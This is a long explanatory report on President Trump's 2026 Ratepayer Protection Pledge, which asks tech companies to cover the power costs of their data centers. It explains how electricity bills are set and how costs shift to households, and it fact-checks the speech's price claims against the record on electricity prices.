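# Trump's 2026 State of the Union Pledge on Data Center Power and the Politics of Electricity Prices

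## How electricity bills are set and how a data center can change them

The Ratepayer Protection Pledge is a voluntary commitment by technology companies to pay for the power plants and grid equipment that their data centers need, so that other customers do not have to. President Donald Trump announced it in the State of the Union address on February 24, 2026. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it on March 4. A data center is a building full of computers that run internet services and artificial intelligence (AI), and a large one can use as much power as a city. Many Americans had come to blame data centers for their rising electricity bills. Whether they were right, and whether a pledge could help, depends on who sets electricity prices and how one ratepayer's costs end up on another's bill. A ratepayer is anyone who pays a utility for power.

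### The parts of a bill and who sets them

An electricity bill pays for generation (power plants and fuel), transmission (moving electricity long distances at high voltage) and distribution (delivering it along local streets). On average, generation makes up 58% of the bill, transmission 13% and distribution 29%, according to the American Public Power Association, which represents city-owned and other public utilities. Regulators can add smaller items, such as help for poor households. Households pay about twice as much per unit as factories. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Factors affecting electricity prices* explains that this is because distributing power to households costs more.

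State utility commissions set the distribution part of the bill. In a rate case, the utility files its accounts and requests a total that covers its running costs plus a return on its invested capital. The commission settles the total, divides it among classes of customers (households, businesses, industry) and approves a tariff, or schedule of prices and terms, for each class. Under the guiding rule of "cost causation," each class should pay roughly what it costs to serve. This rule is hard to apply strictly because, as Martin and Peskoe (2025) point out in *Extracting Profits from the Public*, a sharply critical study from Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, experts have never agreed on how to divide the costs, and the utility holds most of the records. The utility also earns its profit on what it builds, which gives it a reason to welcome very large customers.

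The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission lines and wholesale power sales. It decides how much the owners of high-voltage lines may collect and approves the formulas that divide the cost of new lines among a region's utilities. A state commission must let its utility recover its share from customers, but the commission decides how much of that share households pay.

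There are two systems for pricing generation. In some states, the utility owns the power plants, and the commission approves their cost much as it does the cost of poles and wires. In others, independent companies own the plants and sell into wholesale markets under FERC's oversight, and utilities pass the market price on to customers. Regions with organized markets serve about two-thirds of the country's electricity demand, according to Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). The two systems overlap. Indiana Michigan Power, for example, can build its own plants and also belongs to PJM, the largest US grid, which covers 13 states and Washington, D.C. Most of Texas has a separate market outside FERC's oversight.

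The president does not directly control any of these steps. Presidents nominate FERC's members and designate its chair, but the commission generally acts independently, and state commissioners answer to governors or, in ten states, to voters. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), a Congressional Research Service guide, describes the main formal means of influence, which is the Energy Secretary's power to propose rules to FERC. Secretary Chris Wright used it in October 2025 to ask for quicker grid connections for large loads, meaning customers big enough to require new plants or lines. Bloomberg Law's *US Energy Regulator to Soon Make Data Center Connection Decision* (2026) called the request "highly unusual" and reported that it had raised questions about the commission's independence. FERC acted in June 2026, ordering the six regional grid operators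 under its authority to justify their existing rules or propose new ones. The Secretary can also issue emergency orders to keep power flowing. Neither power extends to the price on a household bill, which partly explains why the White House turned to a voluntary promise. FERC and the state commissions would have to carry out that promise, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection*.

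### Four routes onto other people's bills

**Wholesale energy prices.** Generators offer power at a price for each hour, and the grid operator accepts the cheapest offers first until it has enough. The last offer accepted sets the price for all of them. Suppose that offer is $40 per megawatt-hour (MWh), and a data center's demand then requires another at $60. Everyone buying at the market price in that hour now pays $60, including people who use no more than before. Beer, Chan and colleagues (2026) accept in *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* that this happens, even though the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, funded their work. They add that the effect often fades as new plants open, unless permits or grid connections delay those plants.

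**Capacity prices.** Some regions also pay plants for promising to be available at times of peak demand. Utilities must secure enough of these promises to cover the forecast peak plus a safety margin, and an auction sets the price. Because the auction relies on forecasts, a data center can raise the capacity price before it starts operating. The effect has been worst in PJM. *Will Electric Companies Protect Consumer Bills From Data Centers?* (Jacobs, 2026), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, puts the cost of meeting the new demand there at up to $9 billion a year, while Beer and colleagues attribute only about half of one year's rise in the capacity price to growing demand.

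**Shared network upgrades.** In December 2023 PJM approved $5 billion of transmission projects, citing data center growth, mainly in Virginia, as one of two reasons for them. Martin and Peskoe trace how those costs reach households. PJM's formula divided half the cost according to each utility's share of regional demand and half according to a computer model of who would benefit. Maryland's utilities received about 10% of the total. They assign 66% of transmission costs to households on average, so Maryland households would owe something like $330 million, spread over many years, for lines they did little to make necessary. The defense of this arrangement is that new lines make the whole network more reliable and can let cheaper power through, benefits that PJM's model is meant to measure. That defense is weaker for a $23 million project in Virginia that would serve one data center. Staff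 at the state commission concluded that without the data center the project "likely, if not certainly, would not be needed at this time", yet households would pay about half of its cost under the existing tariff.

A large customer can also reduce its share of network costs by timing when it draws power from the grid. Many utilities bill large customers according to their demand in the single hour when the regional system peaks. A data center that correctly predicts that hour and runs its backup generators during it pays much less. If the utility planned its system to supply the data center at full power in that hour, other customers pay the difference.

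A utility may build lines and plants for a data center that never opens, or that closes early. The remaining customers then have to pay for them. Developers sometimes ask several utilities for the same power to see who can supply it first, so forecasts can count one project more than once. Lawson and colleagues cite a May 2026 Goldman Sachs estimate that only 50–60% of the data center capacity scheduled for the following one to two years would arrive on time.

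### When a new customer lowers the price

Much of what a utility spends does not depend on how much electricity it sells. A substation, for example, costs the same in a busy year as in a slow one. A new customer who pays the ordinary rate therefore covers part of the cost that other customers were paying, and their price can fall if serving the new customer requires little new equipment. This is more likely because the grid has spare capacity for most hours of the year, although it has little on the hottest afternoons and coldest nights.

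There is evidence that data centers can lower electricity prices. Beer and colleagues cite a study by their own consultancy, E3, which found that Amazon's data centers in four utility territories each paid on average $3.4 million more than they cost to serve. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, found that prices generally fell in the states with the most data center growth between 2019 and 2025. Lawson and colleagues report this finding but caution that data centers could affect prices more as they multiply, especially where there is little spare generation.

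A hypothetical utility sells 10 million MWh a year. It has $1 billion in fixed costs and pays $40 per MWh for energy, so its total cost is $1.4 billion and its average price is $140 per MWh. A data center then requests 2 million MWh a year and pays the same average price as other customers.

| Case | Fixed costs | Energy costs | Sales | Average price per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | $1.0 billion | $400 million | 10 million MWh | $140 |
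| It requires $300 million a year of new fixed cost | $1.3 billion | $480 million | 12 million MWh | about $148 |
| It requires $200 million | $1.2 billion | $480 million | 12 million MWh | $140 |
| It requires $100 million | $1.1 billion | $480 million | 12 million MWh | about $132 |
| The utility spends $300 million and the data center leaves | $1.3 billion | $400 million | 10 million MWh | $170 |

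The break-even point is $200 million because existing customers pay $100 of fixed cost per MWh and the data center buys 2 million MWh. In the $300 million case, the data center causes $380 million of cost, including its energy, and pays about $297 million. Other customers pay the remaining $83 million, which is the cost shift. The annual bill for a household that uses 10 MWh a year rises from $1,400 to about $1,483. In the $100 million case, the same household saves $83. If the data center leaves other customers to pay for all $300 million of equipment, the household pays $1,700.

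The table holds the price of energy at $40, an assumption that favors the data center. If the data center's demand pushed the wholesale price from $40 to a little over $48, the whole saving in the $100 million case would disappear. The table's numbers are invented, but ESIG's *Impacts of Large Loads on Electricity Rates*, a primer by the consultancy Brattle, also concludes that the same customer can lower rates in one utility's territory and raise them in another's, depending partly on how much spare capacity the system has.

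### What each remedy closes

A large-load tariff is a separate set of rates and contract terms for very large customers. In the example, the utility would charge the data center for its own $300 million of equipment and $80 million of energy, a total of $190 per MWh, and other customers would still pay $140 per MWh. This keeps the data center's network costs from raising other customers' bills, at least for equipment the utility can trace to the data center. The Smart Electric Power Alliance's *What is a Large-Load Tariff?* counted 104 approved or proposed tariffs and service rules in 37 states by the end of June 2026.

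Tariffs appeal partly because they are public. Many data centers have instead bought power under individual contracts. Martin and Peskoe reviewed 40 state proceedings on such contracts and found that regulators often approved them in short orders with little analysis, and frequently kept the terms secret. But Ohio's commission cannot use a tariff to change the formula by which PJM charges Maryland for a line in Ohio, and a tariff does not lower the market price of energy or capacity. A commission could assign more of the higher cost to data centers, though commissions rarely do. If a tariff charged each data center exactly the costs it caused, one that needed only $100 million of equipment would owe just $90 per MWh, and other customers' price would not fall to $132. Some tariffs add a premium for this reason.

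Take-or-pay terms require a customer to pay for the power and equipment it has reserved, even if it doesn't use them or leaves. E3's *Large Load Tariff Whitepaper* (2026) says this shifts forecasting risk from the utility to the customer. Utilities usually write these terms into a large-load tariff. Under AEP Ohio's tariff, a data center signs for 12 years and pays for at least 85% of its contracted demand, according to NC Clean Energy Technology Center's *Tariff Characteristics and Trends Across the US* (2026). If the data center in the example had to keep paying 85% of its $300 million after leaving, the other customers would pay $144.50 per MWh instead of $170.

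Take-or-pay terms therefore mostly keep the cost of equipment built for a data center from falling on other customers, as long as the contract lasts and the data center is solvent. Utility Dive reports that the average minimum term rose from five years in tariffs proposed before 2025 to 12 years in later ones. But utilities often spread the cost of a plant over 20 years or more, and someone has to pay for the years after the contract ends, so many tariffs include collateral requirements and exit fees. Amazon and others objected to Indiana's regulators that such terms put nearly all the risk on the data center while the utility's shareholders collect a regulated return on the new plant. Amazon argued that short-term contracts with independent generators, or purchases from PJM's markets, would be more efficient.

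The third remedy, which is closest to Trump's promise, is for the data center to supply its own power. If it builds a new plant on its own site and has no connection to the grid, the utility in the example doesn't serve it and the price stays at $140. This closes all four routes, apart from any effect on fuel prices. Martin and Peskoe call this kind of isolation "fool-proof". But the data center also contributes nothing to the $1 billion of fixed costs, so the price can't fall to $132 as in the favorable case.

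Most developers still prefer to buy power from the local utility, and few want to operate entirely off the grid. An analysis cited by Lawson and colleagues found that only a quarter of planned data center capacity was meant to use on-site power, and about 2% of that on-site power was running by mid-2026. A data center that keeps a grid connection in case its own plant fails still needs power lines, and perhaps reserve plants, to be available. Its on-site generation eases energy and capacity prices if it runs at peak demand, but other customers can still be left paying for network costs and equipment the data center doesn't pay for, unless a tariff prevents it.

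The effect on other customers depends heavily on whether the plant is new. Some data centers have sought to connect directly to existing nuclear plants, which takes cheap power away from everyone else. PJM's independent market monitor warned that if every nuclear plant in the region did this, both energy and capacity prices would rise. The utility Exelon estimated that a single such deal would shift between $58 million and $140 million of delivery charges onto other ratepayers. Constellation, which owns the most nuclear plants in the country, dismissed the shift as a "phantom," arguing that other customers would merely miss out on a new contributor to network costs. The arithmetic of the example supports Constellation's point about delivery charges, but that does not resolve the monitor's concern about market prices. The signers of the pledge committed to adding new generation, which would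 resolve that concern if the plants open as soon as the data centers do. However, most of the on-site plants that developers have proposed would burn natural gas, and Perkins Coie notes that the pledge does not address the growing competition for gas and turbines, which utilities also have to buy.

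## The announcement of February 24, 2026

Trump announced the pledge about 40 minutes into the longest State of the Union address on record. The passage is about 190 words long in Rev's transcript, *2026 State of the Union Address* (2026), and took less than a minute and a half of the 108-minute speech. According to Kliger's *What Trump Did and Didn't Say About AI* (2026), Trump mentioned artificial intelligence only two other times, both in passing while praising the First Lady's work.

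### Where the passage stood

The pledge came in a long run of remarks on household costs, which Trump began by blaming Democrats for high prices. He complained that the people who had voted for President Biden's policies "suddenly used the word affordability" after somebody gave it to them, although they had caused the problem themselves. He then claimed that prices for eggs, rent, cars and energy were falling, and moved on to health insurance, prescription drugs, the pledge and home ownership. A listener would have taken the pledge as one more kind of relief for the family budget. Roll Call's *Trump touts push to contain AI energy costs* (2026) likewise treated it as part of a larger focus on affordability, a theme likely to dominate both parties' midterm campaigns.

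Trump did not say that the country needed data centers to lead the world in AI, although Renshaw and Kearney (2026), in *White House to host Big Tech in pledge*, describe the global AI race and the power it requires as a primary focus of his second term. He came closest when he said the companies would be sure of getting electricity. Some technology reporters, including Jones (2026) in *Trump’s State of the Union address largely skips AI*, had expected to hear about the race with China and were surprised by the omission. A day later, White House spokeswoman Taylor Rogers told Axios that Trump was committed to "American AI dominance while simultaneously lowering costs for working families" (*Tech giants to sign AI electricity pledge next week*, 2026).

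### Trump's figures on prices

Trump told Congress that energy prices were falling so far that people "cannot believe it." Five minutes later, he offered to protect people from rising electricity bills. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had published the official price figures in its *Consumer Price Index* (2026) eleven days before the speech.

| Item | Weight in the index | Change, January 2025 to January 2026 |
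|---|---|---|
| Gasoline | 2.9% | −7.5% |
| Electricity | 2.5% | +6.3% |
| Piped natural gas | 0.8% | +9.8% |
| All energy | 6.4% | −0.1% |
| Everything except food and energy | 79.9% | +2.5% |
| All items | 100% | +2.4% |

Higher electricity and natural gas prices had cancelled almost all of the savings from cheaper gasoline. Trump did not mention that electricity prices were rising more than two and a half times as fast as overall prices. He mentioned only a concern that data centers "could" drive up bills. *Trump takes victory lap on energy as electricity prices soar* (Picon, 2026) used a different federal data series and put the increase at 7.1% over the year to December. It also noted that Trump had missed his own one-year deadline for cutting electricity bills in half.

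Gasoline had become cheaper, though not by as much as Trump claimed. He put the price below $2.30 a gallon in most states. *Trump makes false claims about the economy, elections and crime*, by CNN's Dale, found no state average below $2.37 and only two below $2.50. The national average for regular was $2.94 on the day before the speech, according to the federal figure that Picon cites. The motoring organization AAA put it at $2.92 on February 19, the lowest for that time of year since 2021, in *Fuel Prices* (2026). The average had been $3.11 at Trump's inauguration, according to Jacobson (2026) in *What does the Iran war mean for US gasoline prices?* The United States and Israel went to war with Iran days after the speech, and by May regular gasoline cost $4.48, the Energy Information Administration (2026) reported.

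Trump said that he had inherited "record levels" of inflation and that the rate was now "plummeting." Both claims were wrong. As Jacobson (2026) pointed out in *Fact-checking Donald Trump on inflation rate at State of the Union*, inflation was about 2.9% in Biden's last month in office and 2.4% a year later, and even the 2022 peak of about 9% was the highest in around 40 years, not the highest ever. Trump's claim that core inflation was at its lowest in more than five years was nearly right. The Washington Examiner's *Trump boasts of falling inflation during joint address* dates the last reading that low to March 2021, a little under five years before. His figure of 1.7% for the last three months of 2025 is well below the 12-month rate, and it is hard to check because a lapse in federal funding left the Bureau without core figures for October and November. Core inflation also excludes food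 and energy, so it does not measure changes in household electricity bills.

### The claims about power and the grid

Trump said he was telling the companies they had an "obligation to provide for their own power needs," but no law created such an obligation. Hours before the speech, Bloomberg Law's *Trump Seeks Vows From Tech Firms to Cover Data Center Costs* (2026) reported that officials were pressing technology executives to sign "non-binding compacts." Trump's own word, "negotiated," also suggests a bargain more than an order. A few days later in Corpus Christi, Texas, he called the deal "mandatory," according to E&E News' *What to know about Trump's AI deal*. The version the companies signed was voluntary.

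The companies would meet this obligation with power plants built "as part of their factory," by which he meant on the site of the data center. He first said that they "can" build such plants and then, a few sentences later, that they were going to produce their own electricity. The next day Rogers described a looser commitment, saying the companies would "build, bring, or buy" power for new AI data centers. Under that wording, a company could buy from a plant hundreds of miles away and take delivery over the public grid, and its existing data centers would not be covered. The difference is large for households because a data center that buys from a distant plant needs power lines like any other large load.

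Trump justified the on-site plants by saying that the country has "an old grid" that "could never handle" the electricity needed. Critics of the pledge agreed that the grid is old. Aliya Haq, president of the nonprofit Clean Economy Project, described it to Axios as "a hellscape of outdated technology," and called pledges Band-Aids that put off reform of electricity markets and permitting. Trump's "never" is too strong, since the grid runs short mainly when demand peaks. His reasoning also has a gap, because a new power plant does not replace an old transmission line. Some analysts thought Trump should instead push the companies to pay for better grid infrastructure, according to Semafor's *US tech firms set to sign energy pledge* (2026).

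He called the pledge "a unique strategy never used in this country before," though several companies were already using it. NTD's *Trump Announces Data Center Electricity Deal With Big Tech* (2026) lists projects from the previous year that were meant to avoid drawing on consumers' grids. Meta had agreed to put a data center on the site of a planned 400-megawatt gas plant in New Albany, Ohio. Google and the developer Intersect Power had a $20 billion plan to build data centers beside solar farms and batteries. Amazon was backing a plant with 12 small nuclear reactors in Washington State.

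Promises to pay the full cost of grid power were not new either. On the day of the speech, Google's head of energy policy, Marsden Hanna, told a House subcommittee that "we pay our way," both for all of Google's electricity and for the additional equipment its data centers require further up the grid, Roll Call reported. Microsoft and Anthropic had made similar promises earlier in the year. PJM had proposed that large new customers either bring new generation or cut their use when the grid is under stress, as Kliger notes, and Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, had used a budget address to call for data centers to generate their own power. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies concluded that Trump's move confirmed what several companies were already doing. His claim is easier to defend if he meant the national scale, since each of these arrangements covered a single company,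 state or region.

### Could prices fall?

Trump promised that "no one's prices will go up" and that in many cases they would go "very substantially down." At the House hearing that day, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had said that demand from data centers could raise costs, or that the plants built for them could produce more power than the centers need and bring prices down.

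A fall in neighbors' bills is hard to reconcile with the kind of plant Trump described, because a data center that stays off the grid pays none of the utility's fixed costs. To lower those bills, it has to sell its neighbors surplus power or become a customer of the utility. The examples in the White House's *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026), issued that July, fit this pattern. The White House credits an agreement between Amazon and the utility Entergy in Mississippi with about $2 billion of benefits to customers, and says that data center developers' payments to Alliant Energy in Wisconsin support a five-year rate freeze. Both deals involve data centers that are customers of a utility. The White House also praises the developer Crusoe for powering a 900-megawatt campus in Abilene, Texas, entirely from its own gas plant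 and batteries, but claims no saving there for other ratepayers.

The promise that nobody would pay more is hard to keep for a different reason. Energy analysts warned POLITICO, in *‘Maybe a handshake deal’* (2026), that data centers also raise prices by competing for fuel, gas turbines and electrical equipment. A company that builds its own gas plant competes directly for these supplies. In Legal Planet's *Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), a scathing post from the day after the speech, UCLA law professor William Boyd wrote that the wait for a new turbine was three to four years. Trump set no date for the lower prices, saying only that good things would happen "over the next number of years."

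Boyd and the advocacy group Climate Power argued that an administration worried about supply should stop obstructing wind and solar. In the speech, Trump instead boasted that natural gas production was at an all-time high and blamed Democrats' climate policies, which he called the "green new scam," for helping to bring the country to a breaking point. The pledge would also add supply if the companies build new plants rather than just buying power from old ones.

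### What was missing, and what Wright added

Trump did not name any companies, cite any text, give a signing date or describe how the commitments would be enforced. He also did not say when they would take effect or how much households might save (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Trump says he and Big Tech have a deal*). The White House did not immediately answer questions that night from Zeballos-Roig or from the news site NOTUS.

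After the speech, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told Picon that "all of the brand-name hyperscalers" had signed on to the pact. Hyperscalers are companies that build and run very large data centers, and Picon took the phrase to include Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet. Wright also told POLITICO that the companies would "advance some money to add additions to the grid," which Trump had not mentioned. Wright did not say how much money or who would receive it.

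By Wednesday Wright was describing the agreement more cautiously. He told reporters that Trump had set out the objectives of a dialogue and that no developer had refused them, which is well short of signing an agreement. On Thursday POLITICO could not establish whether the administration had finished negotiating, and even Republicans working on data center bills in their own states were still asking the administration for details. One person familiar with the arrangement expected "more like a public ceremony," at which companies would repeat promises they had already made. Renshaw and Kearney's sources similarly expected the text to resemble Microsoft's earlier commitments.

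The White House confirmed a date, March 4, and the names of the seven companies that later signed. Anthropic was not among them. NOTUS reported that Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of external affairs, had announced after the speech that the company was joining the agreement and would cover all consumer price increases caused by its data centers. Renshaw and Kearney's sources had also expected Anthropic to attend.

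### Industry praise and the Democratic response

The companies that commented welcomed the pledge. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called it "an important step." James Burnham, the general counsel of Elon Musk's xAI, said he was proud to take part and that his company had never pushed up its neighbors' power bills. The Data Center Coalition's president, Josh Levi, said the industry would work with officials so that data centers "continue to pay their own energy costs," though critics dispute that they already do. Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI declined to comment on the details when POLITICO asked, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Oracle did not reply. Jefferies expected the pledge to make things harder for existing power plants that hoped to host data centers, because it favors companies that invest in their own supply.

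Governor Abigail Spanberger of Virginia gave the Democratic response from Williamsburg. She began by asking whether Trump was working to make life more affordable, and answered that he was not. In the prepared text, *Governor Abigail Spanberger Delivers Democratic Response* (Office of the Governor of Virginia, 2026), she said voters everywhere had complained to her about the cost of energy, housing, health care and child care. She said Trump's tariffs had cost families more than $1,700 each and that the Republican budget law of 2025 was driving up energy and housing costs.

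Spanberger did not mention the pledge or data centers, even though she had won office partly by promising tougher rules for them. Her text may have been finished before the announcement, but the omission also suited her party's plans. *Virginia Gov. Abigail Spanberger questions whether Americans feel the 'golden age'* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that Democrats planned to campaign in the midterms on a broad message about the cost of living. The administration's reply, which Trump had just given Congress, was that Democrats had caused the high prices and he was bringing them down. Each side had some evidence. Wages had risen faster than prices since Trump took office, as Jacobson notes, but electricity was among the items that had become markedly more expensive.

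### A handshake or a law

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, wrote on X that a "handshake agreement with Big Tech" was not good enough. He argued that Americans needed a guarantee that prices would not soar and that communities would have a say. Representative Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called the pledge a "toothless, empty promise."

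Many Republicans shared this worry but expressed it more politely. Chuck Hufstetler, a Republican state senator in Georgia, praised Trump's statement but called it "maybe a handshake deal" and wanted it codified. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri told Davidson and Brugger (2026, *Republicans welcome Trump action on data centers*) that the plan was a good thing and "we ought to put that into law."

Trump did not ask Congress for legislation on the data center pledge, although he requested it for other policies in the same part of the speech. Immediately before the passage on data centers, he called on Congress to codify his drug pricing program. Immediately after it, he asked Congress to make permanent his ban on large investors buying single-family homes.

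Administration officials accepted that the promises would lack the force of law, but believed that formal, public commitments could create accountability and reassure worried consumers, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Summons Amazon, Google, Meta to Sign Power-Cost Pledge* (2026). The person who described the planned ceremony to POLITICO said the companies would be bound by their unwillingness to anger the president. A pledge was also faster than a law, which would have had to get through Congress. The signing came only eight days after the speech. But the president's displeasure is an uncertain sanction because it depends on his continued interest, and a household that believes it has paid a data center's costs cannot invoke it.

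Boyd proposed that the companies make payments instead of promises. They would first repay the $23 billion that PJM's independent market monitor had attributed to data center demand in the last three capacity auctions. They would then pay in advance for all the power their planned data centers were expected to use, and forfeit the money if they never used the power, a severe form of take-or-pay. The White House's formula covered power for "new" data centers, which left the $23 billion on the bills of PJM's other customers.

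Hufstetler thought the pledge could still help people trying to write binding rules. He told POLITICO that it would be easier to strengthen state law if companies heard the same demand from Washington and from state capitals. But the day after the speech, a Georgia Senate panel advanced a version of his data center bill with fewer consumer protections.

### The cost of the wires

The experts objected mainly that electricity supply is only part of what a data center costs. Brandon Owens, a grid specialist who founded the advisory platform AIxEnergy, told POLITICO that most of the current pressure on prices came from transmission, distribution and "system readiness." He said those costs remain "even if a data center self-supplies generation." According to Techstrong.it, this is because data centers with their own plants often keep a grid connection for backup.

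Owens's "most" will not be true everywhere, because the $23 billion that Boyd wanted back is a cost of supply, and on-site plants that run at peak demand would help reduce such costs. The rest of Owens's point is hard to dispute, and Republicans made it too. Representative Rich McCormick of Georgia, who chaired the House hearing on the day of the speech, said that utilities traditionally spread infrastructure costs across all customers and that households could end up subsidizing upgrades built mainly for industry.

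The administration's answer improved within days, starting with Wright's remark about money for the grid. When the companies signed, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) said they had agreed to cover the cost of all the power delivery infrastructure, which goes well beyond anything in the speech. The White House later pointed to Louisiana, where Meta is to pay the full cost of connecting its Richland Parish data center.

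Connection costs are the easiest of these to assign because it is clear which customer a new substation serves. Catherine Casomar, co-founder of the Better Data Center Project, told Kliger that data centers can raise rates in many ways beyond "the very obvious, direct interconnection" and new generation, and that utilities and state regulators decide how to divide those costs among millions of ratepayers.

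### Peskoe's argument about utilities

Ari Peskoe, who directs Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative and co-wrote its study of data center contracts, told POLITICO that the White House was "putting this pledge on the wrong entities."

Peskoe explained his reasoning in WHYY's *Trump said data centers should build their own power source* (2026). Most data centers get their electricity through contracts with utilities, and state or federal regulators, not the president, must approve any change in what they pay. Utilities are building billions of dollars of transmission lines to serve data centers and spreading the cost over everyone. Peskoe said utilities "hold all the cards" because they can propose reforms regardless of what the companies pledge or the president says. He called the pledge an "unenforceable corporate commitment that has no details."

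Microsoft's January promise illustrates his point. The company said it would ask utilities and commissions to set its rates high enough to cover the cost of its data centers. Even if the request is sincere, they have to agree to it. If a commission keeps its old formula for dividing transmission costs, households will keep paying for part of a line that Microsoft was willing to pay for.

Besides dealing with developers, the administration was pressing PJM to hold an emergency auction in which technology companies could bid for long-term power, Bloomberg reported, and Wright had already asked FERC for new rules on large loads. Companies can fight a tariff, so a pledge that won over more of them would make a regulator's work easier. In December 2024 Google had objected that a separate rate class for data centers would be "discriminatory." By January 2026 Microsoft and the data center companies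 CoreWeave and Equinix were saying they would support one, according to the Office of Senator Warren (2026). Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, had questioned the industry about its effect on bills.

In July, Matthew Freedman, an attorney at the Utility Reform Network, a consumer group, said the industry was opposing a California bill that would protect consumers from price increases caused by data centers. He called the opposition "disappointing, but perhaps not surprising" from companies that had signed the pledge, according to PBS's *Trump expands pledge aimed at shielding consumers from energy cost hikes*.

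## The promise to halve electricity bills and why prices rose

During the 2024 campaign, Trump told voters he would halve their energy prices within a year of taking office. When that year ended on January 20, 2026, the average household was paying more per unit of electricity than on the day of his inauguration. Five weeks later, he announced the data center pledge, which addressed only one suspected cause of the increase. Data centers account for less of the increase nationally than many voters assumed, but their share is growing and is already large in some states.

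### What Trump promised

Trump gave the most cautious version of the promise at a rally in North Carolina in August 2024, when he called halving energy and electricity prices an "ambitious goal" that he intended to reach "within 12 months—at a maximum 18 months" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2026). A few days later in Pennsylvania, he simply told voters that their energy prices would fall by 50%, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump coming up short on promise to cut electricity costs*.

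Trump soon dropped the qualifications. In September he told the Economic Club of New York that his plan would cut energy prices by half or more within 12 months of taking office. He also promised gasoline below $2 a gallon, according to the National Memo's *Nation's Electric Bill Jumped In 2025 Despite Trump's Promise To Slash Cost*. Senate Democrats' *Trump's Broken Promise to Lower Your Energy Bills* quotes a September 18 speech in which he repeated the 12-month deadline and added, "Half!" On October 6 in Juneau, Wisconsin, he again promised to halve energy and electricity costs within a year, according to Heim's (2024) PolitiFact check of his claims about the state's energy costs.

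The 12-month deadline passed on January 20, 2026, and the 18-month deadline on July 20. Households paid an average of 16.63 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh) in August 2024, the month of the North Carolina rally. Two years later they paid 18.16 cents, according to the *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026) from the Energy Information Administration (EIA). That price had risen 9%, while prices in general rose about 6%. To keep the promise, it would have had to fall to about 8.3 cents.

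In Reason's *Trump's 18-Month Deadline To Cut Electricity Prices in Half Has Arrived* (2026), Travis Fisher, who directs energy policy studies at the libertarian Cato Institute, called the pledge to halve electricity bills "an impossible promise to deliver on" because Washington has little to do with retail rates. The make-up of the average bill supports his conclusion. Generation accounts for only about 58% of it, so the cost of power plants and fuel would have had to fall 86% to halve the total if network costs stayed the same.

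### The price record

The table below compares the EIA's average household price with general inflation. The first two rows compare annual averages, and the others compare a month with the same month a year earlier. The monthly prices are EIA figures taken from YCharts' *US Average Retail Price of Electricity in the Residential Sector* (2026), Utility Dive and Common Dreams.

| Period | Price at the end (cents per kWh) | Change in electricity price | General inflation |
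|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2020 | 13.15 | +4% | +9% |
| 2020 to 2024 | 16.48 | +25% | +21% |
| September 2024 to September 2025 | 18.07 | +7.4% | +3.0% |
| December 2024 to December 2025 | 17.24 | +7.1% | +2.7% |
| January 2025 to January 2026 | 17.45 | +9.5% | +2.4% |
| April 2025 to April 2026 | 18.83 | +7.3% | +3.8% |
| August 2025 to August 2026 | 18.16 | +3.4% | +3.4% |

Before 2021, electricity was becoming cheaper relative to other things. Under Biden, its price rose somewhat faster than overall prices, which were rising unusually fast. In the first year of Trump's second term, it rose two to four times as fast as overall prices.

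In February 2026, the month of the speech, the household electricity price was 7.4% higher than a year earlier. For all customers, including businesses, the increase was 9.0%. Facilities Dive (2026) reports much larger increases in Virginia (26.3%), Ohio (21.9%) and Pennsylvania (19.5%). All three states belong to the PJM grid, where the price of reserving power plants had risen sharply.

By August, household electricity prices nationally were rising at the same rate as prices in general, 3.4% over the year. The gap had closed partly because general inflation had sped up. Electricity prices for industrial customers rose faster, by 7.3%.

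The Consumer Price Index is more recent, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics cannot publish a 12-month change for October 2026 because it collected no prices in October 2025, during the lapse in federal funding. Based on the index's monthly changes, electricity prices rose by about 2.7% between March and October 2026, compared with 2.2% for all items. A third of the rise in electricity prices came in October, when they increased by 0.9%.

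### Did bills rise by 30% under Biden?

Trump has defended his record by claiming that electricity bills rose more than 30% under Biden. Electricity prices in the Consumer Price Index rose 10.7% in the year to January 2022, 11.9% the next year, 3.8% the year after that and 1.9% in Biden's last year. Those increases compound to 31%, so the claim is right if it refers to prices in that index.

That figure overstates the increase in bills. The average monthly bill was about $117 in 2020, according to the EIA. Figures from Congress's Joint Economic Committee imply about $143 in 2024, an increase of 22%. The EIA's average electricity price rose 25% over the same period.

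The comparison also leaves out general inflation. Overall prices rose by 21% during Biden's term, so on the index most favorable to Trump's claim, electricity became about 8% more expensive in real terms over four years. In nominal terms, electricity prices rose by an average of 7% a year under Biden and 6.3% in Trump's first year, a small improvement given that general inflation had halved. The worst increases were over by early 2023, and electricity prices had nearly leveled off by the time Trump took office.

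### Why the published figures differ

By mid-2026, at least five figures for the increase under Trump were in circulation, ranging from 6% to 18%. Most are accurate, but they measure different things.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that the price urban households pay for electricity, including taxes, rose 6.3% in the year to January 2026. The EIA's figure for the same 12 months is much higher, at 9.5%, partly because the EIA calculates an average instead of collecting prices. It divides the money utilities received from households by the electricity they sold to them. This average changes when sales grow faster in states with cheap electricity than in expensive ones, or when people use less and spread a fixed monthly charge over fewer units. The 7.1% that POLITICO used after the speech is the EIA's figure for the year to December. Moving the comparison by one month adds more than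 two percentage points, which is a good reason not to rely heavily on any one month.

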